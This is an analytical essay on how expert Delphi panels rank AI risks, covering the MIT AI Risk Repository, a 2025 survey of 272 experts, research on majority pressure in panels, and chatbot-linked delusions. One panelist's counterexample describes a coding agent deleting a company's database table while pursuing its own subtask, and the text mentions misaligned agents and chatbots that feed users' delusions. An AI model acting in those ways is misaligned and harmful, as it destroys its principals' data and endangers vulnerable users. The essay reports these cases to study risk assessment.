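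The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (December 2025) reports nine new frameworks and about 200 new risk categories, or roughly 22 per framework. So additions arrive mainly in batches, when somebody publishes a new classification. The interpreter could type her hazard into the form, but the method relies on copying risks from published frameworks, and she would have no framework to send.

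We think the team's answer defends the repository well but only weakly defends a panel that uses it as a fixed questionnaire. Organisers have to choose a version before the first round, and members rate that version in every round, whatever the team adds in the meantime. Unless the organisers let members propose additions, the panel's list also isn't open to correction as the database is.

A common list also makes gaps harder to notice. Panels that share a list all miss the hazards it omits, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. With different lists, a hazard missing from one may appear on another, and someone comparing the results can notice the difference. The repository has fewer gaps than any of its sources, but if every panel used it, the result could still be the collective blind spots that Slattery wanted to prevent.

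The team could make new gaps easier to notice by publishing the risks that are hardest to place. They already assign some risks to a domain but not to a subdomain. If several unrelated authors described similar risks that ended up in this group, that would be an early sign that a heading was missing. Organisers could then put those risks to a panel, in their original wording, before the next revision.

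## The 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts and its fixed list of 24 risks

In the autumn of 2025, members of the team that built the AI Risk Repository asked 272 experts about its categories of risk. The researchers chose 24 risks in advance and asked which were most severe, who was most vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham, Michael Noetel, Peter Slattery and Neil Thompson, of MIT and the University of Queensland, published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

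### Who took part and what they rated

The researchers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked them to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people they invited in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America.

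Members needed either two years' experience in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Saeri and colleagues explain that comparing 24 technical risks takes specialist knowledge, which general forecasters lack. But the rule also excludes people who know a hazard from their own work and have never studied AI risk, such as the court interpreter, whose hazard would have been lost before the first questionnaire.

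Experts marked the risks they knew about and rated only those. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and the average expert marked about eight risks.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes new precautions against AI risks, and once for a future with affordable precautions. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were, and how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing the risk. Besides the severity questions, that makes 28 ratings per risk, or 224 for an expert who rated eight risks in full.

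The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw the panel's earlier answers and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

### The most severe risks, according to the panel

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval for that mean |
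|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severity scores are so close that the order of these five means little. The mean chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With affordable precautions, it stayed above 10% for five.

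In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against adding these probabilities together because the categories overlap. Slattery told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the results show what experts think deserves attention now and are not a prediction.

### A list meant to cover everything

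In the first round, the experts rated the 24 risks and could explain their ratings in comment boxes. The researchers also asked them, in an open question, which three risks worried them most. Saeri and colleagues don't mention asking what was missing from the list. An expert could have typed a new risk into one of the boxes, but the researchers don't describe any procedure for adding it to the list.

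One expert asked for a separate category in the list of actors for people subject to an AI decision, such as someone denied a loan because a bank's system is biased. The researchers still reported results for the same seven actors. They may have thought that "affected stakeholder" already covered such people, since their full definition includes members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions. But the short definition on the form mentioned only those "indirectly affected", and a rejected applicant could reasonably consider the effect direct.

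The researchers chose the repository's categories because no other list was as comprehensive. They describe the categories as designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every risk belongs in exactly one. Experts had to rate clearly distinct risks, and the researchers "needed confidence that the full risk landscape was represented".

Elsewhere in the paper they are less confident, acknowledging that not every catastrophic scenario fits neatly into the categories and that their choice of list may omit or obscure some outcomes. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count as "dangerous capabilities" or as "weapons and cyberattacks".

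The fault tree experiments showed that people can overlook a particular risk even when a list has a place for it. The 24 categories did not even have a branch for "all other problems".

Multi-agent risks were a late addition to the list. In September 2025, 109 panel members said they knew enough to rate them, more than for 15 of the other risks. Many of these experts might already have known about the problem a year earlier, but the form would not have included it.

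The list also mixes harms with causes of harm. Slattery told Burnham that competitive dynamics is a risk that creates other risks, and experts had to decide how much of the resulting harm to count. One expert put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at 40% because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because other categories already cover its consequences. Experts who split this way on the same risk would give it different ratings even if they agreed completely about what will happen.

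According to MIT Sloan, the team will next examine public documents from AI developers and large companies to see whether these organizations' responses are in proportion to the experts' concern. A company could do well in this comparison while ignoring a hazard that was never on the list.

### AI welfare: on the list but not on the scale

The form had a separate line for the possible mistreatment of AI systems, under "AI welfare and rights". Forty-eight experts said they knew enough to rate this risk, but the form had no suitable way for them to answer.

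Experts judged severity using a table that described each level of harm in ten areas. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public website, lists these as deaths and injuries, broken infrastructure, damaged property, lost money, environmental harm, harmful content, discrimination, and setbacks for human rights, democracy and privacy. None of the ten covers harm to an AI system.

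The researchers told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems. In that column, a catastrophe means the complete abolition of rights, or a human rights disaster affecting millions of people across continents. It is hard to see how to adjust this definition, because AI systems have no recognised rights to lose, and a million copies of one model might count as a million victims or as one.

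The questions about vulnerability had the same problem. The seven actors are all people or organisations, and the 14 sectors are branches of the human economy, so experts had nowhere to record that an AI system itself might be vulnerable.

In their comments, experts interpreted the risk in different ways. One, who had published on the topic, thought that only the developers of general-purpose AI were vulnerable, because they would be responsible if they created a conscious being. This expert was more worried that people would treat AI systems as conscious when they are not.

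A second expert put the chance that the risk is "nothing" above 99.999%. Otherwise, this expert thought, AI developers might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. The scale can't represent this view. If the expert gave catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance and negligible harm the rest, the mean severity would be 1.000004, compared with 1 for someone who saw no risk.

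A third expert expected catastrophically bad decisions about AI rights in the 2030s, after the study's five-year horizon. A fourth named the neglect of AI welfare as one of their three greatest concerns and feared it could normalise "a profound moral catastrophe".

Saeri and colleagues saw from such comments that experts had struggled with the question. The researchers left AI welfare out of the main figures on severity, actors and sectors, and put its ratings in the supplement. They also warned that the low ratings "should not be read as expert judgment that the risk is unimportant". They think the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

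Leaving AI welfare out of the figures was sensible, but the headline results still include it. The researchers state in the abstract that all 24 risks had more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with affordable precautions, and MIT repeats this on the public website. For AI welfare, that percentage combines answers from experts who understood the question differently.

Without the comment boxes, AI welfare would have looked like a risk that 48 knowledgeable people had considered and found minor.

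### What the experts saw between rounds

Before revising their answers, experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings. They could also read other members' anonymous comments below a summary written by an AI model. The form already contained their own answers from the previous round.

A histogram preserves an unusual rating better than a median does, because the rating remains visible as a small bar at the edge. But it also shows the person who gave that rating how few others agree. For a risk with 125 raters, one person's answer makes up 0.8% of the histogram.

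A comment can make the same expert much more prominent than a rating can. Saeri and colleagues reproduce the feedback on AI systems that pursue their own goals, a risk that 125 experts said they knew about. The feedback contains twelve comments on the reasoning behind the ratings, so a lone expert who wrote one would have supplied a twelfth of the arguments. Other members could read that comment in its original words and judge whether it made sense, while an expert who gave only a number had no such chance to persuade them.

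Members who were short of time may have read only the summary. In this example, the AI-generated summary did include minority views. Some experts thought AI systems have no true goals, and one warned that many slightly misaligned agents could cause billions in losses. The researchers say they checked the AI-generated content. Still, any summary leaves things out, and a hazard that appears in a single comment is easy to drop.

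One panelist quoted this summary and disputed the view in it that harm comes from the human values imprinted in a model and not from the model's own goals. The panelist didn't claim that the summary was inaccurate, but thought the view relied on too human an idea of a goal. Their counterexample was a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's database while working through a checklist it wrote for itself. The agent's subtask can conflict with what the company wants even if the agent has no feelings or consciousness.

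In this case, someone read a minority view in the summary, disagreed with it and gave an argument against it. But the researchers showed the summary in the third and final round, so the sceptics probably had no chance to reply.

Pre-filled answers help preserve a lone view, because an expert who changes nothing keeps the same rating. They also make an unchanged rating hard to interpret, since the expert may have considered and rejected the other arguments or may have skipped the question.

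Some experts explained why they changed or kept their ratings. One raised the rating for schools' vulnerability to multi-agent risks from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other comments, and pointed out that several AI tools might combine sensitive data about the same student. An expert on false information acknowledged being outside the consensus but still rated every actor at least highly vulnerable, because none of them has a reliable way to check facts at scale. Experts who moved their ratings towards the majority without commenting left no record of their reasons.

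### How an average can hide one expert

Suppose one of the 34 experts on environmental harm had given a 90% chance of catastrophe and the other 33 had given 5%. The mean would be (90 + 33 × 5) / 34, or 7.5%, the same as if all 34 had answered 7.5%. Someone who reads only the mean can't tell whether the whole panel is mildly worried or one member is very alarmed.

An average can also make concern look more widespread than it is. If two of the 34 experts had put the chance at 90% and the other 32 had put it at 5%, the mean would be 10%, and the risk would join the group that the researchers highlight.

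The experts' answers seem to have varied widely. For cyberattacks and weapons, the 95% interval around the mean runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. If all 84 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk answered, this interval implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. Nobody could answer below 0%, and the mean was 21%, so many experts must have given low figures while some gave very high ones. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

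The paper's main chart plots one curve for each risk, which is the average of the experts' own distributions, so it doesn't show how many experts held each view. The curve would be equally high at "catastrophic" whether every expert gave catastrophe a 20% chance or a fifth of them were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. In the second case, somebody should urgently check the minority's reasons.

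### Consensus with sixteen dissenters

The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity because they thought such thresholds unsuitable for answers given as distributions. No risk could therefore fail a vote on its severity.

The researchers set a consensus threshold for ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90% of the ratings had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. A minimum share also had to match the median exactly, but this share is given as more than 60% in the methods section and more than 50% in the supplement.

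Lack of transparency had 163 raters, so a consensus would require at least 147 ratings within one point of the median. If the median were 5 ("primarily responsible"), the other 16 experts could all answer 1 ("not at all responsible") and the researchers would still report a consensus. This holds under either version of the second condition, which would require 98 or 82 experts to choose the median itself.

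Any usable consensus rule has to allow some dissent, and Saeri and colleagues reasonably describe theirs as conservative. Whether to trust the majority depends on what the dissenters know, which the ratings don't record.

In one of the study's clearest agreements, experts said almost unanimously that sectors such as accommodation have low vulnerability. That sector's full name was "Accommodation, Food, and Other Services", because the researchers had merged some official categories to keep the list manageable. The "other services" included civic, social and religious organisations.

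In a comment on cyberattacks, an expert wrote that this sector includes groups holding data on some of the world's most vulnerable people. The expert cited a 2022 attack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that compromised the data of more than 515,000 people, including missing persons and people separated from their families by war or migration. According to a comment on disinformation, false stories about such organisations can cost them funding or even lead to violence.

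Most raters probably had hotels and restaurants in mind. They may well have been right about those, but their agreement is weak evidence about a refugee charity. Raters had no separate item for the charity, so the researchers can't recover a rating for it from the data.

### Which comments the researchers published

The supplement contains three to five comments for each risk. Saeri and colleagues required each comment to be clear, mention something concrete, add reasoning that the other excerpts lacked, and reflect a pattern that appeared across multiple experts. Read strictly, the last criterion would exclude a reason that only one expert gave, even if it was the best one.

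The study did include views that went against the majority. One expert argued that the companies that deploy AI systems are mainly responsible for their security, and that the consensus blaming developers "doesn't reflect reality". Another thought the panel had misunderstood what developers can technically do about polluted information. Several experts may have shared these views, which would then have met the criterion. Including a hazard that only one member had noticed would have been harder to justify.

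The researchers also used some comments more than once. A remark about criminals who add AI to their hacking tools appears under three risks, and the two repeats took places that could have gone to other experts. The excerpts carry no identifiers, so readers can't tell how many people wrote them or what experience a dissenter had.

There is a good reason for this anonymity. The panel included nine people from leading AI companies, and MIT Sloan notes that reporting contributions only in aggregate limits the influence of individual interests. But it also limits how much one expert's knowledge can influence the results. The researchers could have described each commenter's type of work without naming them, at least when the description would not identify anyone.

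### Where the study kept disagreement visible

The severity question let experts express an unusual concern without exaggerating it. An expert who expected moderate harm could still give catastrophe 10 of the 100 points. If the researchers had asked for a single level, that expert would have chosen "substantial" and the study would not have recorded their concern about catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues also state that all their data is publicly available. This partly remedies the problem with averages, because other researchers can count how many experts gave a risk a very high probability and look for groups with unusual views, but they can't recover a risk that nobody was able to rate.

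All 272 experts saw all 24 risks, including those outside their expertise, and chose up to three that worried them most. Their choices varied widely, and even the most popular one, cyberattacks and weapons, appeared in only 26.8% of the answers.

Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth on this question but 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have chosen prominent risks from outside their own field, or that their concerns included things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second explanation is plausible because the study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence, loss of autonomy and weaker social ties, and none of the ten areas of harm closely matches these.

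One expert described overreliance as a gradual loss of critical judgement that "evolves silently" and is extremely difficult to reverse. Others mentioned suicides linked to chatbots, but under two other risks, loss of human agency and competitive dynamics. Experts could rate overreliance, but the scale may therefore have left out much of what worried them, a milder version of the problem with AI welfare. Their comments made the mismatch obvious for AI welfare, whereas the main clue for overreliance is that the researchers asked about the same risks in two ways and got different answers.

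## Feedback experiments: do panel members move because of reasons or because of the majority?

In the study of 272 experts, members who moved towards the majority without commenting may have done so because of an argument or only because they saw the histogram. A good counterargument is a reason to drop a hazard, but a large majority against it may only mean that most members have never come across it.

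In the 1970s, researchers tried to isolate the effect of the majority by giving panels false results. If members move towards an invented majority without having read any arguments for its view, they are responding to the majority itself.

### Panels that received false feedback

Cyphert and Gant (1971), in *The Delphi Technique*, surveyed people about goals for the school of education at the University of Virginia. They included a bogus goal, which members at first rated below average. They then told members that it had received a high rating, and in the next round members rated it well above average. Cyphert and Gant concluded that a Delphi study can mould opinion as well as collect it.

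Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer tried the opposite in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology* (1975) and made a goal look less popular than it was. Their panel was a class of 21 transport planners, who considered a new two-mile link between a city centre and its suburbs. Each member wrote down up to five objectives for the project. The researchers grouped the 77 objectives under nine goals, and the class rated each goal's importance on a nine-point scale.

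After the first round, members saw a histogram and a mean for every goal. For the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low, the researchers drew a false histogram with a much lower mean. They chose this goal because members seemed to agree on it, and they expected the false result to surprise them. The false histogram came with no written comments.

After seeing the false histogram, enough members lowered their ratings to change the distribution by 38%, the equivalent of eight people out of 21 choosing a different number. None of the eight goals with honest feedback changed by as much as 30% in that round. The researchers then showed members the real second-round ratings, and the third-round distribution looked much like the first again. They suspect that members felt free to return to their original view because the group seemed to be moving toward it. The mean still ended about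 0.3 points lower than it began.

This experiment used one small class and one false histogram, and the question of how important low costs are has no correct answer that members could have held on to. But OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, counts three experiments with false feedback, and in all three the average opinion moved toward the false figure.

Organisers of an AI panel are unlikely to invent ratings, but they can return a misleading figure by accident. For example, they might merge a serious hazard with a trivial one and report a single median for both. Members who were worried about the serious hazard would then see a majority against them that doesn't exist.

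Anonymity doesn't seem to protect members from this kind of pressure as well as the inventors of the method hoped. O'Brien reviews 19 studies, from 1936 to 1974, that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones. Thirteen found no difference in the answers, and most of the other six found differences of little practical importance. The studies suggest that removing names changes people's answers less than one might expect, but they used ordinary questionnaires, so they don't show what happens when members learn how the rest have voted.

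### Who changes an answer

Scheibe and colleagues also found that the further members were from the most common rating, the more likely they were to move towards it between rounds. This analysis left out the goal with false feedback. About 15% of members who had already chosen the most common rating also changed their rating, which the researchers treated as background noise.

A panel member whose answer is far from the group's may be wrong, and then moving toward the group is sensible. Mulgrave and Ducanis (1975), in *Propensity to Change Responses in a Delphi Round as a Function of Dogmatism*, asked some questions for which this explanation is more plausible and others for which it is less so. Their panel was a class of 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers. Some questions covered facts the class knew little about, such as the number of farms in the United States, and some covered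 schools. Others asked what American values would be in 1980 and what they ought to be. Members saw the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and their own previous answer, but no reasons.

The researchers analysed the members who scored highest and lowest on a test of dogmatism. In both groups, members changed more than half of their answers that lay outside the middle half of the panel's answers, and fewer than a third of those inside it. This was true even for the questions about what values ought to be, where the two groups changed 59% and 72% of their outlying answers. Someone guessing the number of farms has good reason to trust the median of a whole class, but it is much less clear what a teacher can learn from a median about which values the country should have.

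*Consensus in the Delphi Method* (Barrios et al., 2021) also found that panellists were more likely to change a decision when it conflicted with the majority's. This alone doesn't show why they changed, because a panellist in the minority usually faces more counterarguments as well as more opponents. *Judgment Change During Delphi-Like Procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) therefore studied majority influence together with two other possible causes, the panellist's expertise and confidence.

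There is only weak evidence that the panel members who know most are also the most confident and hold firm while others move, as they ideally would. Scheibe and colleagues found only sketchy signs that less confident members converge more. In OBrien's review, some studies found that members' ratings of their own expertise affected the results, and others found no effect. A panel therefore can't assume that an expert who gives way knew less than the people she gave way to.

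Some members may also give way without changing their minds. In a questionnaire after the transport study, members who ended close to the majority tended to be less satisfied with the process and said they found it hard to exchange ideas through the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues feared that anonymity may have encouraged such members "to capitulate, but only on paper". OBrien also cites two studies in which convergence weakened as the time between rounds grew. A few extra weeks should have made less difference if arguments had persuaded the members, although they may also have forgotten the arguments.

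### When revision makes the answer better

Movement towards the group isn't necessarily a fault. To find out whether it helps, researchers need questions with known answers.

Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, asked two groups 20 general knowledge questions and varied the feedback members saw before revising their answers. Telling members the percentile of each of their answers within the group worked no better than showing them the median and quartiles. When the researchers added one relevant fact about the question to the median and quartiles, accuracy rose significantly and members changed more of their answers.

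Rowe and Wright (1996) compared forecasters who received reasons from other members with others who received statistics or answered again without feedback. Those who received reasons changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, the new forecasts tended to be more accurate, which was not generally true in the other groups. If this pattern holds on AI panels, many changed ratings in a round would not show that members have learned much, and a few changes after an exchange of arguments may be more useful.

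Delphi groups can still become more accurate with purely numerical feedback. Rowe and Wright describe an explanation in which the better-informed members keep their estimates while the others move towards the group's. Suppose the right answer is 8. Two informed members give it, and three others guess 2, 3 and 4, so the mean is 5. If those three each move 30% of the way towards the mean and the informed pair don't change their answers, the mean rises to about 5.4, which is closer to the right answer even though nobody has explained their estimate.

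This works much less well when only one person is informed. If one member of 30 gives a 9 and the other 29 give a 3, the mean is 3.2. After the 29 move 30% of the way towards that mean, the new mean is 3.26. If the organisers return the median instead, which is 3, the 29 have no reason to move. The lone member could keep giving a 9 for ten rounds without much effect.

In *Improving the Delphi Process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) draw on social psychology to argue that organisers should feed back the reasoning behind members' answers, so that a good argument can persuade members even if it is unpopular. The experiments with known answers support this advice, but most of them tested students on short factual questions. Reasons may be harder to judge when the question is how much harm an AI system could cause by 2030, which nobody can look up.

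### Randomised trials in working panels

Health researchers have tested feedback in panels whose results they intended to use. Many of these panels choose a core outcome set, a list of outcomes, such as survival or pain, that every trial of a treatment should measure. Like a panel on AI risks, they decide which items on a long list matter enough to keep. They can also miss knowledge held by a minority, because patients may care about effects that few doctors think to ask about.

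Brookes and colleagues (2016), in *Three Nested Randomized Controlled Trials of Peer-Only or Multiple Stakeholder Group Feedback Within Delphi Surveys*, randomly assigned patients and professionals to receive feedback showing either only their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings. They found some evidence that seeing both groups' ratings brought patients and professionals closer to agreement on which items to keep.

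MacLennan and colleagues (2018) found no such effect when they compared three feedback strategies for a core outcome set in prostate cancer. Their paper is titled *A Randomized Trial Comparing Three Delphi Feedback Strategies Found No Evidence of a Difference in a Setting with High Initial Agreement*. The high initial agreement is a likely explanation, because any kind of feedback has little disagreement to change when nearly everybody already agrees. The trial therefore can't rule out an effect on a divided panel.

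*The Effect of Controlled Opinion Feedback on Delphi Features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) reports an experiment run inside a real Delphi study and describes the results in its subtitle as "mixed messages".

The trials by Brookes and MacLennan varied whose ratings members saw. They didn't compare ratings with arguments, so they don't show whether reasons or majorities move people. They also can't show whether the members who moved were right to do so, because there is no independent way to check which outcomes are important. But they suggest that whose ratings patients and doctors see can affect which items they keep. If so, pooling the ratings of court interpreters and software developers in one histogram could affect an AI panel's result.

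### Agreement without any change of mind

Agreement on a panel could rise even if no member changed a rating, because dissenting members may leave. Bardecki (1984), in *Participants' Response to the Delphi Method*, found that members with extreme views were more likely to drop out than those closer to the group average. The study was not fully controlled, so the extreme views may not have caused the departures.

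Suppose eight of 30 members rate a hazard 9 and the other 22 rate it 3. Before the last round, four of the eight leave in frustration and two of the 22 leave because they are too busy. The share of members who consider the hazard serious falls from 27% to 17%, although everyone who stays gives the same rating as before.

Drop-out rates vary widely. OBrien mentions one study that lost about 80% of its panel and two others with return rates of about 30%, and warns that the people who continue may be a strongly self-selected group. The study of 272 AI experts kept far more of its panel, with 58 people not completing all three rounds. Organisers can easily check for this problem by comparing the first-round ratings of those who left and those who stayed. If these are similar, departures probably explain little of the agreement, although members may also leave because of something they read after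 the first round.

The way organisers measure consensus can create a similar illusion. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015) used computer simulations of panels whose experts knew nothing. The simulated experts gave random ratings from 1 to 10 in the first round, and in each of the next two rounds they moved towards the nearest cluster of popular ratings. The researchers varied how far the experts moved, from not at all to all the way, and calculated nine measures of agreement at the end.

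The table shows how much some of these measures changed from the lowest to the highest level of agreement the simulation produced as conformity varied. It also shows how much they changed when conformity stayed fixed and the panel grew from six experts to 50. A value of 1 would mean that the measure depended entirely on that feature.

| Measure of agreement | Effect of conformity | Effect of panel size |
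|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) | 0.504 | 0.021 |
| Share of pairs of experts who agree | 0.480 | 0.015 |
| Share of experts who chose the most popular rating | 0.429 | 0.116 |
| Share of questions with a unanimous answer | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| Share of experts in the most popular band of three ratings | 0.200 | 0.130 |
| Interquartile range | 0.083 | 0.396 |

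A panel of conformists can therefore look much more united than a panel of stubborn people, even though neither knows anything. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it was the measure most sensitive to conformity. The interquartile range was the least sensitive to conformity, but it changed far more than the other measures with the size of the panel. The simulation assumed that people conform, so it shows how conformity would affect each measure but not how common conformity is.

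Scheibe and colleagues proposed measuring stability instead of consensus. They compared the histograms from two successive rounds and counted how many members would have to move to turn one into the other. For one goal in the transport study, this was six of the 21 members (29%) after the first round and two (10%) after the second. They treated a change under 15% as stable and recommended stopping there even if the panel remained split, so a lasting split counts as a finding.

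But the rule works only for groups of dissenters. On a panel of 21, three members could change their ratings and the histogram would change by only 14%. If the one person who rated a hazard as critical gave way, it would change by 5% and the organisers would call the result stable.

### Why a fact known to one member seldom counts

In the cases discussed so far, the panel member in the minority has had to defend a rating. She may also know a fact that would change her colleagues' minds if they took it into account, but experiments on group discussion suggest that they often won't.

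Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president. One candidate had more good points than either of the others. When every member had the full descriptions, 83% of the groups chose this candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the best candidate's good points among the four members, so that each saw only a few of them and a rival looked better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Each group still had all the information between its members, but only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

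*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups talked far more about facts that all members had than about facts that only one member had. They were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

There are several plausible reasons for this. A fact that only one person knows is less likely to come up than a fact that four people know, and if it does come up, nobody else can confirm it. Members also arrive with a preference based on what they have read, and may see little need to look for facts that would overturn it.

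An anonymous panel avoids part of the problem. In a meeting, people speak one at a time, so when several of them repeat a familiar point, less time is left for an unfamiliar one. On a written form, all members can comment at once, and organisers can send every comment back to the panel in full. If the interpreter describes the smooth translations once, all 29 colleagues can read about them.

Other parts of the problem remain, and some may get worse. Her colleagues still can't confirm what she has seen. If the organisers return only ratings, members can't pass facts to one another. Lu and colleagues found that groups communicating by computer shared no more of their unique facts than groups meeting in person, which suggests that writing alone doesn't solve the problem. But members of those groups could question each other directly, while a Delphi panel communicates through the organisers'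 summary.

Colleagues may also read an unfamiliar idea and reject it. OBrien describes an experiment by Nutt in which experts and consumers drew up health plans separately. The experts' plans were considerably better, but the consumers' plans were more innovative, and the experts found them unacceptable. Given the difference in quality, the experts may have been right. Still, an AI panel made up entirely of specialists would probably be unreceptive to a new idea from outside the field, even if it were sound.

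The task in the hidden-profile experiments is also easier than a real panel's in one respect, because the facts are true and together point to a right answer. An AI risk panel has to decide whether the interpreter has noticed a real pattern or generalised from two bad days in court.

### How a rating can fall from 9 to 5.9 without an argument

A simple model shows how much a small tendency to follow the majority could matter. The interpreter rates her hazard 9 on a nine-point scale, and the panel's median stays at 3. Each time she sees the median, she moves her rating 30% of the way toward it. Her second rating is 9 − 0.3 × 6, or 7.2. The gap is now 4.2, so her third rating is 7.2 − 0.3 × 4.2, or about 5.9. After *t* revisions, her rating is 3 + 6 × 0.7ᵗ.

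Panels often treat a rating of 7 to 9 as "critical". Drumm and colleagues describe a study on medicines for older people that kept an outcome if at least 75% of members rated it 7 to 9. The interpreter's rating has fallen below 7 by the third round, though nobody has given her a reason to think the hazard is less serious than she believed.

| Share of the gap closed at each revision | First rating | Second rating | Third rating |
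|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| 18% | 9 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 9 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 9 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

A member who closes more than about 18% of the gap at each revision will be out of the band after two revisions. On a form that accepts only whole numbers, a member who closes 30% of the gap each time would go from 9 to 7 and then to 6, which is also outside the band.

The same thing can happen to a sizeable minority. Suppose eight of the 30 members start at 9 and the other 22 at 3, and all eight follow this rule. The share of the panel calling the hazard critical falls from 27% in the first round to zero in the third. Someone who reads only the final table would conclude that the panel had considered the hazard and unanimously judged it less than critical.

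The 30% is an illustration, not an estimate of how people behave. The model also assumes that the median stays fixed, that members respond only to the median, and that they all move by the same fraction. The simulation by Birko and colleagues uses a similar rule, except that experts move towards the nearest large cluster of ratings, so a big enough minority can hold together. They advise counting a smaller group as a cluster only if it is at least half the size of the largest. Eight people facing 22 are too few to meet that threshold, so they would move towards the majority as the interpreter does.

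Real members probably move less smoothly. Perhaps 30% of the remaining dissenters switch to 3 in each round, while the others don't move. The average rating among the original dissenters would still be 7.2 after one round and 5.9 after two, so the averages alone wouldn't show that 49% of them were still at 9 after the second round.

Moving towards the median is often correct. If all 30 members had equally good information and made independent errors, the best estimate would be close to the average of their ratings. The interpreter should then give her own rating a weight of one thirtieth and close about 97% of the gap. To justify closing just 30%, her evidence would have to be worth as much as that of about 68 colleagues.

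But the colleagues' errors are unlikely to be independent, because many of them have read the same papers and worked on the same kinds of systems, so they may all overlook the same thing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the other 29 opinions is only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. Closing 30% of the gap would then be right if the interpreter's evidence were worth four to five times as much as one colleague's. That is quite plausible, since she has watched dozens of hearings and the others have never attended one.

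The second step, from 7.2 to 5.9, is much harder to justify. The interpreter already took the majority into account when she lowered her rating to 7.2. If the next summary contains the same median and no new arguments, she learns almost nothing from it, and by moving again she counts the same 29 opinions twice. But if she has explained her concern in a comment, and her colleagues have read it and kept their ratings, that is some evidence against her view, especially if one of them has written down why.

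## Delusions linked to chatbots: a hazard first raised by one psychiatrist

In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard was in a similar position to the invented court interpreter. In the November issue of *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, he asked whether chatbots such as ChatGPT might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, often involving hallucinations or delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them. By 2026, psychiatrists were writing regularly about "AI psychosis", but the standard list of AI risks still had no category for it.

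### The warning of 2023

Østergaard observed that chatbots write so realistically that users easily feel they are talking to a real person, even though they know they aren't. He thought this tension might contribute to delusions in people already inclined to them. Users also can't see how a chatbot produces its answers, which leaves a suspicious person plenty of room to speculate.

The psychiatrist had no cases to report, so he made up examples based on known types of delusion. In one, a person is convinced that a foreign intelligence agency is using the chatbot to spy on them. In another, someone stays up all night with the chatbot, believes they have worked out how to save the planet from carbon emissions, and emails the plan to Al Gore. Either delusion could develop without the chatbot saying anything false.

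Others had connected chatbots with delusions before. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant that users believed the program understood them, and did not claim that it made them ill. We know of nobody who raised the clinical question about modern chatbots in print before Østergaard, though a doctor or a worried relative may well have raised it less publicly.

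### The first cases

Østergaard (2025) returned to the question two years later in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*. With the word "guesswork", he acknowledged how little evidence he had started with. By then, people had begun to send him accounts of delusions involving chatbots. The follow-up is three pages long, and the journal accepted it two days after receiving it, so it is better read as expert opinion than as a study.

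According to the encyclopedia article *Chatbot psychosis*, journalists were collecting similar accounts of people who came to believe that chatbots were sentient, channelled spirits or revealed conspiracies. Dolan (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that Østergaard's hypothesis now looked "uncomfortably prescient". Østergaard was more cautious. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that he called for systematic research because anecdotes were multiplying but evidence was lacking.

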